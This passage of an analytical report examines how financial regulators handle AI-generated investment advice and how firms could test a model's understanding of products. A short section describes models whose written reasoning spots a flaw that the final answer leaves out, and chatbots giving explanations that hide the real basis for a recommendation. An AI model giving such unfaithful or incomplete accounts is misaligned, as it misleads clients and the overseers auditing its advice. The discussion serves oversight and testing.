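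Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager that trades on the output of computer models rather than a retail robo-adviser, settled with the SEC in January 2025. Its employees recognised by March 2019 that staff could alter live models without approval, but the firm did not fix the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, and the firm made trades for clients that it otherwise would not have made. The SEC treated the delay as a breach of fiduciary duty. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties, partly for separation agreements that broke a whistleblower protection rule, and repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that the changes had harmed.

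All of these firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC did not allege in any of the cases that a recommendation was wrong for a particular client. Schwab could probably have kept its cash allocation, or something close to it, if it had described it truthfully. Betterment's tool did less than the firm had led clients to expect. Two Sigma's case comes closest to a question of competence, since the SEC penalised the firm for leaving a known weakness in its models. But the weakness concerned who could edit the models, and nobody alleged that the models analysed investments incorrectly. A firm reading these cases would learn to describe its algorithm accurately and control access to it, but would learn much less about how well the algorithm must assess a product or a client.

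### FINRA on generative AI

In *Regulatory Notice 24-09*, published in June 2024, FINRA reminded brokerages that its technology-neutral rules cover generative AI, including language models, whether the firm built the tool or bought it. It stressed Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. FINRA created no new duties in the notice, but it invited firms to say where its existing rules were unclear or fitted the technology badly.

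FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 was more specific. It had a separate section on generative AI, and Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that it was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents. FINRA suggested that firms have both business and technology experts review a proposed use before approving it, and then test the model for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. It also suggested that after launch, firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version was in use at a given time, and have people regularly check the outputs for errors and bias.

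Keeping a record of the model version helps when a client complains in November about a recommendation from March, because the firm may have replaced the model twice since then. Without the record, nobody could establish which model gave the advice, and rerunning the client's question on the current model would prove little. FINRA also listed outdated training data, which caused the hypothetical model's mistake about GWG, among the causes of skewed output.

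FINRA presents almost all of these suggestions as things firms "may want to consider", and it states that the report creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of old ones. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) nevertheless reads the report as a sign that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, or adapted quality-control testing, before it will accept that a firm's written supervisory procedures are reasonably designed. That reading is persuasive because Rule 3110 is binding, "reasonably" is a flexible word, and an examiner judging a firm's supervision will naturally compare it with FINRA's published practices. A brokerage that had followed none of them could say that they were optional, but it would need other evidence that its supervision worked.

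FINRA did little more about agents than name risks such as a lack of domain knowledge. Its questions for firms were about what an agent can access, where a person should step in, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. FINRA did not suggest how to find out whether an agent has the knowledge it needs.

In the blog post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described the types of AI agents that brokerages were beginning to explore. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) dates the post to January 27. FINRA staff had asked numerous brokerages how they were using agents. Conversational agents identify what a user wants and carry out tasks across several systems. Trade execution agents analyse the market, generate strategies and place trades, with varying degrees of human oversight. Others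 write software, detect fraud or watch for market manipulation. None of these categories is defined by giving advice, although a conversational agent inside a brokerage could easily end up recommending a fund.

Ruppert added that agents, unlike human employees, lack tacit knowledge, and may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. The lack of tacit knowledge makes a know-your-product duty difficult to meet. An experienced broker, for example, may distrust a bond because he remembers how a similar one failed, even if he has read no rule telling him to. But Ruppert was only offering observations, with the usual disclaimer that the post changed no requirements, and he did not say what a firm should do about the missing knowledge.

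FINRA published its next oversight report on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warned that AI agents can act beyond their intended scope and compound their own hallucinated errors. It suggested firmer safeguards than before, including narrow access to the firm's systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

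That last safeguard is hard to reconcile with the trade execution agents Ruppert had described in January, since an agent with no access to trading systems cannot execute trades. It would stop an agent from buying an L Bond on its own, but not from telling a broker or client that the bond was safe, and most of the harm in the Western case came from people acting on that sort of belief.

### The rule the SEC proposed and withdrew

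In July 2023 the SEC proposed, by three votes to two, a binding rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive data analytics. The proposal covered any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts, guides or directs investors' behaviour. A firm using one in its dealings with investors would have had to determine whether the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors' and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

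A trading app's software might learn, without anyone at the firm intending it, that a certain notification makes customers trade more options, which earns the firm more money. Under the SEC's proposal, the firm would have had to test for this effect and remove it, not just disclose it to customers. The SEC chose not to exempt models so opaque that a firm could not tell how they reached their output. A firm unable to assess a model for conflicts would have had to change it or stop using it with investors.

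Critics objected that the definition was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet, and that existing duties already dealt with conflicts. Both objections have some force, because the definition was very broad and the Schwab case shows that the SEC could punish a firm for using a conflicted algorithm without a new rule. But in that case the SEC relied on Schwab having described the algorithm misleadingly. The proposal's main addition to the law was that it would have applied even to a firm that disclosed its conflict fully and accurately.

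The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others from the previous administration, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act. The withdrawn rule would not have imposed a know-your-product standard on any system. If a model with no conflict of interest had misread the prospectus for L Bonds and recommended them, it would still have complied.

### What SEC examiners now look for

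The SEC has no special rule for automated recommendations, so its expectations are easiest to see in its annual examination priorities. It published the fiscal 2026 priorities on November 17, 2025, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) saw increasing attention to AI in them. Examiners planned to check whether firms described their AI accurately and whether automated tools produced recommendations consistent with investors' profiles. The second check applies customer-specific suitability to an algorithm's output, and it is probably the agency's plainest statement of that idea since 2017.

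On October 23, the SEC (2026) announced its fiscal 2027 priorities for examining more than 34,000 registered firms and other bodies. The emerging technologies of interest include "super intelligence", a term that does not indicate how capable the software is. *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) explains that an executive order of September 29 directs federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

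Hunter also cites a comparison by the law firm MoFo, which found that the emphasis had moved from what firms claim about their own AI to how they protect themselves against AI used by others, for example to fake a voicemail from the chief executive ordering a transfer. The change may matter less for recommendations than it appears to, because the general priorities apply however a firm arrives at its advice. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that examiners will look at how advisers build recommendations and whether a product fits the client in its liquidity, volatility, time horizon, likely performance in different markets and costs, including exit costs. An adviser whose software put money a client needed for a roof into a stock fund would have trouble showing that the time horizon fit.

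For brokers, the reviews under Regulation Best Interest will focus on rollovers, account types, costs, and whether firms considered reasonably available alternatives. They will pay extra attention to certain products, including private placements, structured products and single-stock ETFs. An ETF, or exchange-traded fund, usually holds many securities, but a single-stock ETF tracks one company, often with leverage that multiplies the stock's daily gains and losses. Software that treated every product with "ETF" in its name as a cheap way to diversify would make the kind of mistake the product duty is meant to prevent.

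SEC staff gave advisers a further warning in a risk alert on June 9, 2026, Almazora reports. The alert described conflicts of interest that advisers had failed to disclose, or had disclosed in incomplete or misleading ways. It was not about AI, but Schwab paid $187 million for the same fault.

The SEC's examiners will also use AI. Hunter reports that it is supposed to supplement their judgment, not replace it. The agency has not imposed that limit on the advisers it inspects.

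### Does a person have to check the advice?

Regulators elsewhere have been more willing to answer this question. The strictest is Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which issued a circular on generative AI language models to licensed firms in November 2024. The SFC classes investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these it expects a firm to validate the model, test whether its answers remain reliable when users reword a question, and have a person check each output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. The firm must also tell clients that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be wrong.

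Under these conditions, a firm could use a model to draft advice for its staff. It would struggle to offer a chatbot that recommends funds in real time, because someone would have to read every answer first. The SFC licenses the firms its circular addresses and can consider their conduct when judging whether they are fit to keep their licences, even though the circular is not legislation.

Canada takes a similar position in softer language. In *Staff Notice 11-348*, published in December 2024, the Canadian Securities Administrators said that securities law regulates activities, not the technology behind them, and that firms could use AI to support their work for clients. But staff questioned whether current AI systems could reliably satisfy the suitability duty, including the requirement to put the client's interest first, if they made investment decisions with no person involved. In 2015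 guidance on online portfolio managers, Canadian regulators had already assumed that a registered individual would remain responsible for each client's suitability assessment, even if software did most of the work.

Staff expressed that doubt two years ago, and models have improved a great deal since. The staff did not say what evidence would change their minds, so a Canadian firm with a much better system still has no benchmark to meet.

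Australia has accepted advice without a human adviser since 2016, when the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) published *Regulatory Guide 255* on digital advice. ASIC expects a firm to review its algorithms' advice regularly after it is given, rather than check each client's advice individually. If a review finds an error, the firm should be able to suspend the service until it fixes the error. The firm should also screen out people the service cannot help, such as a client who needs the money next year when the tool is built to recommend long-term funds.

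In the European Union, a firm that gives advice wholly or partly through an automated system remains fully responsible for assessing suitability. This requirement is binding and appears in the detailed rules that accompany MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. Britain inherited it. In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, issued a statement applying the same principle to newer AI. ESMA warned about hallucinations and about firms and clients relying on AI too heavily, but did not ask for a person to approve each recommendation. It also reminded firms that staff may be using public tools such as ChatGPT, with or without management's knowledge, and that firms need controls for this too.

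### Who has to understand the algorithm?

ASIC says that at least one person in the business should understand the technology and algorithms behind the advice, and at least one should be able to review the advice itself. A responsible manager must also meet the training and competence standards that apply to human advisers. ASIC wrote this for systems that followed fixed rules, where an engineer could trace why the system had put a client in a given portfolio. Nobody can trace a large language model's recommendations in that way. A firm using one could describe how the model works in general and how it performed in tests, but it is unclear whether ASIC would count that as understanding the algorithm.

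Newer documents set looser standards. ESMA wants a firm's management body to have an appropriate understanding of how the firm uses AI, and holds it responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The SFC expects suitably qualified staff from business, risk, compliance and technology to manage the model. Canadian regulatory staff recommend that people who use an AI system know enough about AI to use it properly, and that firms consider how far they can explain its output.

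ASIC surveyed 23 licensed financial firms in 2024 and found 624 uses of AI, existing or in development. Nearly half of the firms had no policy addressing fairness or bias towards consumers.

The FCA has published the least on this point. It has no rules specific to AI and relies on its general ones, chiefly the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime makes named managers accountable for their part of the business. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach as too passive and asked for practical guidance on how the existing rules apply to AI. The FCA plans to publish examples of good and poor practice. These could be quite useful if they include a real recommendation and explain what the firm should have checked, but much less so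 if they describe how to set up an AI committee.

The table compares what a firm should do under each of the main documents. These documents all interpret or supplement binding rules but are not binding rules themselves.

| Document | Human review of advice | Testing | Someone who understands the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC staff, robo-adviser guidance (2017) | Not required; the firm should disclose how far people are involved | Suggested, before and after launch | Not addressed directly |
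| FINRA, oversight report for 2026 | Suggested, as part of monitoring | Suggested | Suggested, through technology experts in the approval process |
| ESMA, statement (2024) | Not for each recommendation | Expected | Expected of the management body, in general terms |
| Canada, Staff Notice 11-348 (2024) | Expected in practice where AI would decide for a client | Expected | Expected, as adequate knowledge of AI among users |
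| Hong Kong SFC, circular (2024) | Expected for every output, before the client sees it | Expected, including reworded questions | Expected, as qualified staff in several functions |
| ASIC, *Regulatory Guide 255* (2016) | Expected regularly, after the advice | Expected, with a documented strategy | Expected of at least one named role |
| FCA, examples of good and poor practice | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published |

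### Must the model itself understand the product?

No regulator in the table asks that the software itself understand the investments it recommends. Where there is a legal duty to understand an investment, it falls on a firm or a human being. MiFID II, for example, explicitly requires investment firms to understand the instruments they offer or recommend. FINRA's remark about domain knowledge comes closest to treating a lack of understanding as the software's own defect, but FINRA offered it as a risk to consider.

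This is sensible because regulators can fine a firm or ban a person, but a model has no licence they can revoke. Technology-neutral rules also avoid the need for a legal definition of machine understanding, which would be hard to write and would probably soon be out of date.

But the guidance deals mostly with understanding the model, which is different from understanding the product. If Western had given its brokers an AI system to recommend bonds, an engineer could have known exactly how the system retrieved passages from a prospectus without knowing that a senior lender had priority over the L Bond holders. Western's chief compliance officer had a report on the bond's risks, but might not have known whether those risks affected the system's recommendations. Each could have satisfied part of the guidance while the system kept recommending the bond to retired truck drivers.

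Hong Kong's reviewer could close this gap if the reviewer knows the product well enough to notice what an answer leaves out. A reviewer who only checked facts could approve "The L Bond pays up to 8.5 percent a year" and "GWG has issued these bonds for years". Both are accurate, but a client who read only those sentences would have badly misjudged the risk. In Australia's model of digital advice, no person reads the answer before the client does, so the firm's understanding of the product protects the client only as far as the software reflects it. The firm would have to test the software on that product to find out whether it does. FINRA, ESMA and ASIC all want firms to test their systems, but none of them has said which questions about a product a system should be able to answer before recommending it.

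## What would it mean for an AI to understand a product?

Neither Regulation Best Interest nor Canada's National Instrument 31-103 defines what it means to "understand" an investment, which mattered little while every recommendation came from a person. When software picks the product, "understand" could have three meanings. The firm's staff might have to understand the product, while the AI only passes on their work. The person or system that makes the recommendation might have to understand it. Or understanding might be a set of abilities, such as stating the product's terms, working out what could happen to the client's money, spotting unsuitable buyers and recognising gaps in one's own knowledge.

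The choice matters most when a model recommends an approved product for a reason nobody at the firm considered. Suppose a brokerage's analysts approve a fund as a source of income for retired people. The fund holds floating-rate loans, which are loans to companies with weak credit at interest rates that move with the market. The firm's chatbot then tells a 45-year-old client to put $40,000 into the fund because she has a $200,000 floating-rate mortgage. If rates rise, her mortgage will cost more, but the fund will pay her more.

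The idea is clever but only partly right. If rates rise by one percentage point, she pays about $2,000 more in interest a year, while the fund earns her about $400 more before fees and defaults. Paying $40,000 off the mortgage would also save her $400 of that increase, without the risk of a company defaulting. In a recession, the fund might lose value just as she loses her job. The analysts knew that companies could default, but they had no reason to consider what that would mean for someone relying on the fund to help with a mortgage.

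### If only the staff need to understand

The care obligation in the eCFR binds only firms and the people who work for them. When a chatbot advises a client directly, only the firm can owe the duty, and its staff are the natural place to look for an understanding of the product. Canadian regulators also let registrants divide the work of understanding a product. Under the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Companion Policy 31-103CP Registration Requirements, Exemptions and Ongoing Registrant Obligations* (2026), an individual who recommends a ready-made portfolio must understand its make-up, its risks and whom it would suit. The adviser who chose its securities is responsible for understanding them.

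The brokerage could therefore argue that, as a firm, it understands the recommendation because its analysts understand the fund and its engineers understand the chatbot, but nobody there has considered the mortgage. Clause (A) of the care obligation covers the risks, rewards and costs "associated with the recommendation", and these can depend on the purpose for which the firm recommends a product. Approving the fund as retirement income does not establish whether it is good protection against rising mortgage payments.

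As in the Western case, the person recommending a product must understand it, even if the firm already does. According to the SEC's *Staff Bulletin*, financial professionals cannot rely solely on their firm's approved list and remain responsible for "personally understanding" what they recommend. The bulletin has no legal force, but it cites a 2022 settlement with UBS. The SEC had charged the bank because its advisers did not sufficiently understand how much clients could lose on a complex options strategy, although someone else at a bank of that size presumably did. The Canadian Securities Administrators likewise say that the firm's approval of a security "is not enough" to meet the individual's separate duty.

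A firm could avoid the problem by limiting the chatbot to reasons its staff have reviewed. For example, it might recommend the loan fund only for retirement income. This is a respectable design, but it would also rule out good new reasons, which are much of the point of using a capable model instead of a questionnaire. The firm would also need to know that the chatbot had acted on an approved reason, rather than attaching one to a choice it made on other grounds.

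### If the recommender must understand

It is right to require understanding from whatever makes the recommendation, because the mortgage idea came from the chatbot. But the duties do not bind software, and Canadian registrants may not outsource suitability decisions. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Staff Notice and Consultation 11-348* (2024) repeats this rule for firms that buy AI systems from third parties.

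The requirement could still work as a condition on the firm. A brokerage would then have no reasonable basis for a recommendation unless the system that produced it understood the product. But someone would have to decide whether software can understand anything, which philosophers have disputed for decades. If no machine can, every automated recommendation is a breach, even the good ones. If fluent explanation counts as understanding, nearly every current model passes.

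In the 2024 notice, Canadian staff took a more practical approach. They consider it "problematic" to use AI directly in suitability decisions for clients unless the firm can assure a high degree of explainability, meaning that a person can follow how the system reached its output. Without it, the firm may be unable to show that it understands and controls the decision well enough to be responsible for it. For the loan fund, someone at the brokerage would have to be able to see that the mortgage drove the choice, and how much weight it carried. This returns the duty to people, who must now understand the decision as well as the product.

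### If understanding is a set of abilities

A chatbot with the four abilities would handle the client's case differently. It could state that the fund lends to weak companies, what it charges and how quickly an investor can sell. It could work out that $400 offsets only a fifth of $2,000. It would see that the fund suits her badly if her employer is the kind of company that borrows from such funds. It would also ask whether her mortgage rate has a cap before describing the fund as protection, because it would recognise that this matters and that it doesn't know the answer.

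The Canadian rule, as consolidated by the OSC (2023), Ontario's securities regulator, is the best support for this approach. It ties understanding to the suitability determination, so how much an individual must understand depends on what they need the understanding for. In the American guidance, the SEC staff also list things a model can get right or wrong, including a product's likely performance in different market conditions, its potential losses, its total costs and its role in the client's portfolio. They say that a firm without sufficient information about a client should generally decline to recommend anything until it has that information, so they already expect people to recognise what they don't know.

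The fit is imperfect because both rules are partly about effort. A broker who studied the loan fund carefully may have complied despite misreading one term, but guessing everything correctly without opening the prospectus does not count as compliance. A good test score is therefore not enough. The firm must also take reasonable care to find out whether the chatbot can handle this particular product, including for purposes its analysts did not foresee. With that condition, treating understanding as a set of abilities handles the hard case best, because it does not matter who thought of the mortgage first.

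### Correct definitions and wrong applications

This approach has a weakness if a model can describe a product correctly but fail to apply the description. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this happens often and that exams designed for people may not reveal it.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that examinations work on people because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. More formally, an interpretation of a concept labels each possible example as valid or invalid. A set of questions is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that matches the correct one on those questions matches it everywhere. But a model may have an interpretation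 that no human would have. It can then answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere, which they call Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Russian legend.

A broker's licensing examination and the test some Canadian dealers set on their due diligence memos are both roughly attempts at a keystone, a set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand the subject. If models can pass such tests without that understanding, a firm learns much less from a model's pass than from a new employee's.

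Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them by classifying examples, generating new ones under constraints, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time, but after a correct definition the models got about 27 percent of the classifications wrong and failed 40 percent of both the generating and the editing tasks. (The published classification figure is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing.) GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write one, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme.

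The researchers also tested models for consistency. Each model produced an example or non-example of a concept and then judged it in a separate query. The models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time on average, from under 2 percent for o3-mini to 32 percent for GPT-4o. In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. About 31 percent of the time, the grades conflicted with what the models had set out to write. o3-mini did no better than average on this test, so a model that is consistent on one test may not be on another.

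Mancoridis and colleagues consider the objection that one definition is too little to show understanding even in a person. They simulated a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Someone who is right 95 percent of the time would get ten in a row only about 60 percent of the time, so this standard would fail many competent people. They also answer the worry that their tasks were too hard with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Testing people on the same tasks would have given much better evidence. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the errors were ordinary slips, or disagreements over hard cases such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias.

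The models all date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable, so the error rates are a poor guide to how a new chatbot would perform. *PotARCin* (2026) extends the approach to abstract puzzles, testing whether a model that can describe a puzzle's rule can also use it. Because it replaces the original concepts with puzzle rules, it cannot show whether newer models still make the original mistakes. Neither project tests financial products. Even so, a firm should not conclude that its chatbot can apply a loan fund's terms just because it summarizes them well.

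### How far the comparison with human brokers goes

Defenders of AI advisers can reply that regulators don't observe a broker's understanding directly either. The SEC looked at what Western's brokers had read, where they had trained and what they said they believed, and inferred that they had misunderstood the L Bonds. Its staff say the care obligations involve an objective evaluation of the advice at the time the client received it. The Canadian Securities Administrators likewise ask what a reasonable registrant with a similar business model would have done in the same circumstances, and do not judge a decision by later events. If diligence and conduct are enough for people, it seems unfair to require software to prove it has an inner state of understanding.

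This reply is largely right, and it is another reason to treat understanding as a set of abilities. But conduct is weaker evidence about a model than about a person in several ways.

A model can repeat the same error with every client. Suppose a firm has 500 brokers with 100 clients each, and 2 percent of the brokers misunderstand the loan fund. Those ten brokers may mislead 1,000 clients. If the firm replaces all the brokers with one model that has a 2 percent chance of the same misunderstanding, the expected number of misled clients is still 1,000. But there is now a 98 percent chance that no one is misled and a 2 percent chance that all 50,000 clients are. Correcting the model would fix the advice for everyone at once, which is an advantage over retraining brokers. Until then, though, the firm has no brokers whose different advice might expose the mistake. If several firms license the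 same model, comparing the firms' conduct may not expose it either.

A model can also change without anyone at the brokerage noticing. A broker who understands the loan fund will probably still understand it months later, but a supplier's update can make a model's earlier test results out of date. Under Canadian law, when a firm makes a new registered individual responsible for a client's account, it must review whether the account and its holdings are still suitable. The list of events that trigger this review does not include replacing the model behind a chatbot, even if the model has far more influence on what the client buys than the individual does.

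The hardest difference is that a language model generates explanations in the same way as any other text, with no guarantee that they accurately describe how it reached its answer. The chatbot may tell the client that it chose the loan fund because of her mortgage, when the real reason was the fund's high yield or its place at the top of the product list. If the firm removes the mortgage from her profile and the chatbot still recommends the fund, the mortgage was probably not the deciding reason.

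Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This can help, because the reasoning may influence the answer, but the two can still differ. In *RPCBench* (2026), which tests how models handle false premises in recommendation tasks, seven models gave 31,172 responses with written reasoning. Among the responses whose reasoning identified the false premise, 27 percent (6,625) did not identify it in the final answer. A chatbot could similarly note in its reasoning that $40,000 is too little to offset the mortgage, and then recommend the fund without telling the client. A firm that kept the reasoning could discover this omission, but it could not discover an influence on the answer that was left out of the reasoning.

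People also give reasons that are not their real ones. Regulation Best Interest allows for this by defining a conflict of interest as an interest that might sway a broker "consciously or unconsciously". But an investigator can compare a broker's explanation with his emails, his pay and his colleagues' testimony. The Canadian Securities Administrators note that a firm can record a person's reasoning and the data behind it for a later audit, but that with an opaque AI system it can be difficult to establish which factors mattered and how much. A chatbot's saved explanation may be much less reliable evidence than an adviser's file note, even though the two look alike.

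To check such systems for conflicts of interest, Canadian staff suggest analysing how outputs vary with inputs, which does not require trusting the explanation. The brokerage could likewise check whether its chatbot recommends the loan fund more often to clients with floating-rate mortgages than to otherwise similar clients without them.

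## How can a model's knowledge of a product be tested?

Brokerages already have ways to check whether people know enough about investments, starting with licensing exams. In the United States, a new broker usually takes the Securities Industry Essentials (SIE) exam, which covers markets and rules in general, and then a longer exam for the specific job, such as the Series 7. Many investment advisers' staff take the Series 65 instead, which requires 92 correct answers out of 130, according to NASAA, the association of state securities regulators. People who fail may try again after a waiting period, which FINRA will shorten from January 19 (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA cuts exam retake waiting periods for aspiring brokers*).

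None of these exams covers the particular products a firm sells. Many firms have a committee of sales, risk, legal and compliance staff that examines each new product before anyone may recommend it. The committee works out how the product makes and loses money, what it costs and who should not buy it. The firm then trains its staff on the product and may test them, as some Canadian dealers do with their due diligence memos.

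Researchers have tested language models on many licensing and certification exams. They have published far fewer tests like the one on the memo, though that kind of test is closer to what the know-your-product duty requires.

### How models score on the exams

*How Much Does ChatGPT Know about Finance?* (Fairhurst and Greene, 2025) analysed more than 10,000 answers to questions from the SIE and the Series 6, 7, 65 and 66 exams. According to Verdickt, GPT-4 got 84.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions right and the free ChatGPT-3.5 just over 63 percent. GPT-4 was therefore comfortably above the pass mark of about 71 percent for the Series 65, an adviser licensing exam, while ChatGPT-3.5 was below it. Fairhurst said in Washington State University's *ChatGPT errors show it cannot replace finance professionals, yet* that "passing certification exams is not enough". Both models did worse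 on specialised tasks, such as determining a client's insurance coverage or tax status.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models have done far better on harder exams. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification has three levels, which move from basic knowledge through case studies to building portfolios. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 980 mock-exam questions. All six newer models passed every level. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6 percent on Level I, and GPT-5 led Level II with 94.3 percent. On Level III, the best scores were 86.4 percent on multiple-choice questions and 92 percent on written answers.

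The mistakes were spread unevenly across topics. Ethics was a persistent weakness, and even the best models got 17 to 21 percent of the Level II ethics questions wrong. GPT-5 also missed 9 of the 12 Level III questions on measuring investment performance, although it made almost no errors in quantitative methods. The numbers of questions are small, but the results show that a high overall score can hide a poor score on a single topic.

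The newest results come from *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), a Japanese study that ran each model three times on 321 questions from six exams held between May and August 2026. Claude Fable 5 averaged 95.8 percent, GPT-6 Astra 93.6 percent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with publicly available weights, 83.4 percent. Claude Fable 5 answered every question on the financial planning exam correctly in all three runs, but scored 79.4 percent on the exam for tax accountants.

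Missing knowledge caused most of the errors in the Japanese exams, and arithmetic caused few. Models often stated a legal provision's purpose correctly but could not list its requirements. A similar gap would matter for an investment product, because a client's loss often depends on a condition in the small print. Access to the web and a computer terminal helped every model, raising GPT-6 Astra's score to 97.3 percent.

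### Why a pass is weak evidence about one product

The brokers who sold GWG's L Bonds for Western International Securities needed a licence. The licensing exams covered what a secured bond is, but not that a senior lender had first claim on GWG's insurance policies.

A licensing exam samples a whole field, so it can include at most a few questions on any type of product and none on a note that a bank issued last week. A model that gets 95 percent of the questions right might make all its mistakes on that type of note. The exam also supplies the relevant facts, whereas an adviser has to find them in a long prospectus. CFA Institute's *AI Can Pass the CFA® Exam, But It Cannot Replace Analysts* (2025) similarly argues that AI should be expected to excel on exams that test a well-defined body of knowledge.

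Scores on practical work can be much lower. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports on research into money-laundering investigations in which the best of 14 models had a pass rate of 43 percent. The tasks and pass standards differ too much for a direct comparison with the CFA results, but a firm cannot assume that a model's exam performance will carry over to the firm's own work.

The exams are still useful as a first screen because they are easy to run. A model that cannot explain how bond prices respond to interest rates should not recommend a structured note. But a firm also needs to test the model's knowledge of the product itself.

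### A test on two products

Suppose a brokerage wants its chatbot to recommend two products. The first is a fund that returns twice an index's daily return. The second is a bank-issued note that pays interest and repays the full investment at maturity unless the index ends below 60 percent of its starting level. In that case, the holder loses the same percentage of the investment as the index has lost. If understanding is a set of abilities, the brokerage can test the chatbot for each ability on both products.

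A test could begin by asking the chatbot to recall the fund's fee, daily multiple and reset frequency, and the note's barrier, maturity date and issuer. The firm should ask for the passage that supports each answer, because the model may otherwise rely on what is typical of such products.

In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig tried something similar for the German central bank, which must check whether securities qualify as collateral. They compared the terms their system extracted from real prospectuses with human annotations. About nine in ten of the securities the system accepted were eligible. Redemption terms, which determine what a holder gets back, were among the hardest to extract, and the currency was the easiest. The models also did better on shorter documents, even though the longer ones fitted within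 their input limits.

The models in that study were already old, so current ones would probably do better. The researchers' method is more useful than their scores. They checked the extracted terms as well as the final verdict, because a system can reach the right verdict from the wrong term. They also found that simple text matching treats $10,000 and $100,000 as nearly the same. A product test therefore needs to compare numbers exactly.

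The next test is calculation. If the index starts at 100, rises 10 percent and then falls 10 percent, it ends at 99. The fund rises 20 percent to 120, then falls 20 percent to 96, so its loss is four times the index's rather than twice. In general, after a rise of *r* and a fall of *r*, the index ends at 100(1 − *r*²) and the fund at 100(1 − 4*r*²), before fees. After ten such pairs of days, the index is at about 90 and the fund at about 66.

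A model may have wrongly learned from this familiar example that such funds always return less than twice what the index does. If the index rises 10 percent on both days, it gains 21 percent and the fund gains 44 percent, which is more than twice as much. The test should include both paths.

The chatbot should work out that the note pays 100 if the index ends at 61 and 59 if it ends at 59, so a two-point difference in the index costs the holder 41. It should also recognise that the note pays 100 if the index ends at exactly 60, because that is not below the barrier. It should recognise that the holder may lose money even with the index at 90 if the issuing bank has failed.

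Changed terms show whether the chatbot is applying the document or repeating a typical example. The brokerage can move the barrier from 60 to 65 and leave every other word alone:

| Index at maturity | Payment with barrier at 60 | Payment with barrier at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 100 |
| 65 | 100 | 100 |
| 61 | 100 | 61 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 59 | 59 | 59 |

A chatbot that still answers 100 for an ending of 61 has missed a change that costs the client 39. The firm can also change the fund. It would end the first example at 91 if it tripled each day's return, and at 98 if it doubled the return over the two days as a whole. The firm should also check that the answer stays the same after irrelevant changes, such as renaming the issuer.

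The chatbot must also recognise the buyers it should refuse. FINRA warned in 2009 that leveraged funds that reset daily are typically unsuitable for retail investors who plan to hold them for more than one trading session. A client who wants to put the fund in her pension and leave it there should therefore be easy to refuse. So should a client who needs the whole 100 from the note for a house deposit. The test also needs acceptable buyers, such as an experienced trader who will hold the fund for a day and can afford the loss, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by refusing everyone.

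Some investments suit nobody. One example, from the samples in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), is an unregistered offshore platform where customers bet on price movements over as little as 60 seconds and account managers press them to deposit more. The paper found that models spotted fraud better than people did. This is encouraging, but a fraudulent platform has warning signs that a legitimate leveraged fund lacks. The fund is dangerous mainly because of who buys it and how long they hold it.

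The brokerage could test whether the chatbot recognises gaps in its own knowledge by asking about a note that does not exist, or by removing the barrier from the term sheet and asking what the note pays at 61. The chatbot should say that the information is missing. *RealFin* (2026) removed necessary facts from finance exam questions and found that general-purpose models tended to guess instead of noticing the gap. The brokerage could also ask about products whose terms have changed. In 2020 the fund company Direxion cut the daily multiple of several funds from three to two, so a model relying on older documents would have overstated both the gains and the losses.

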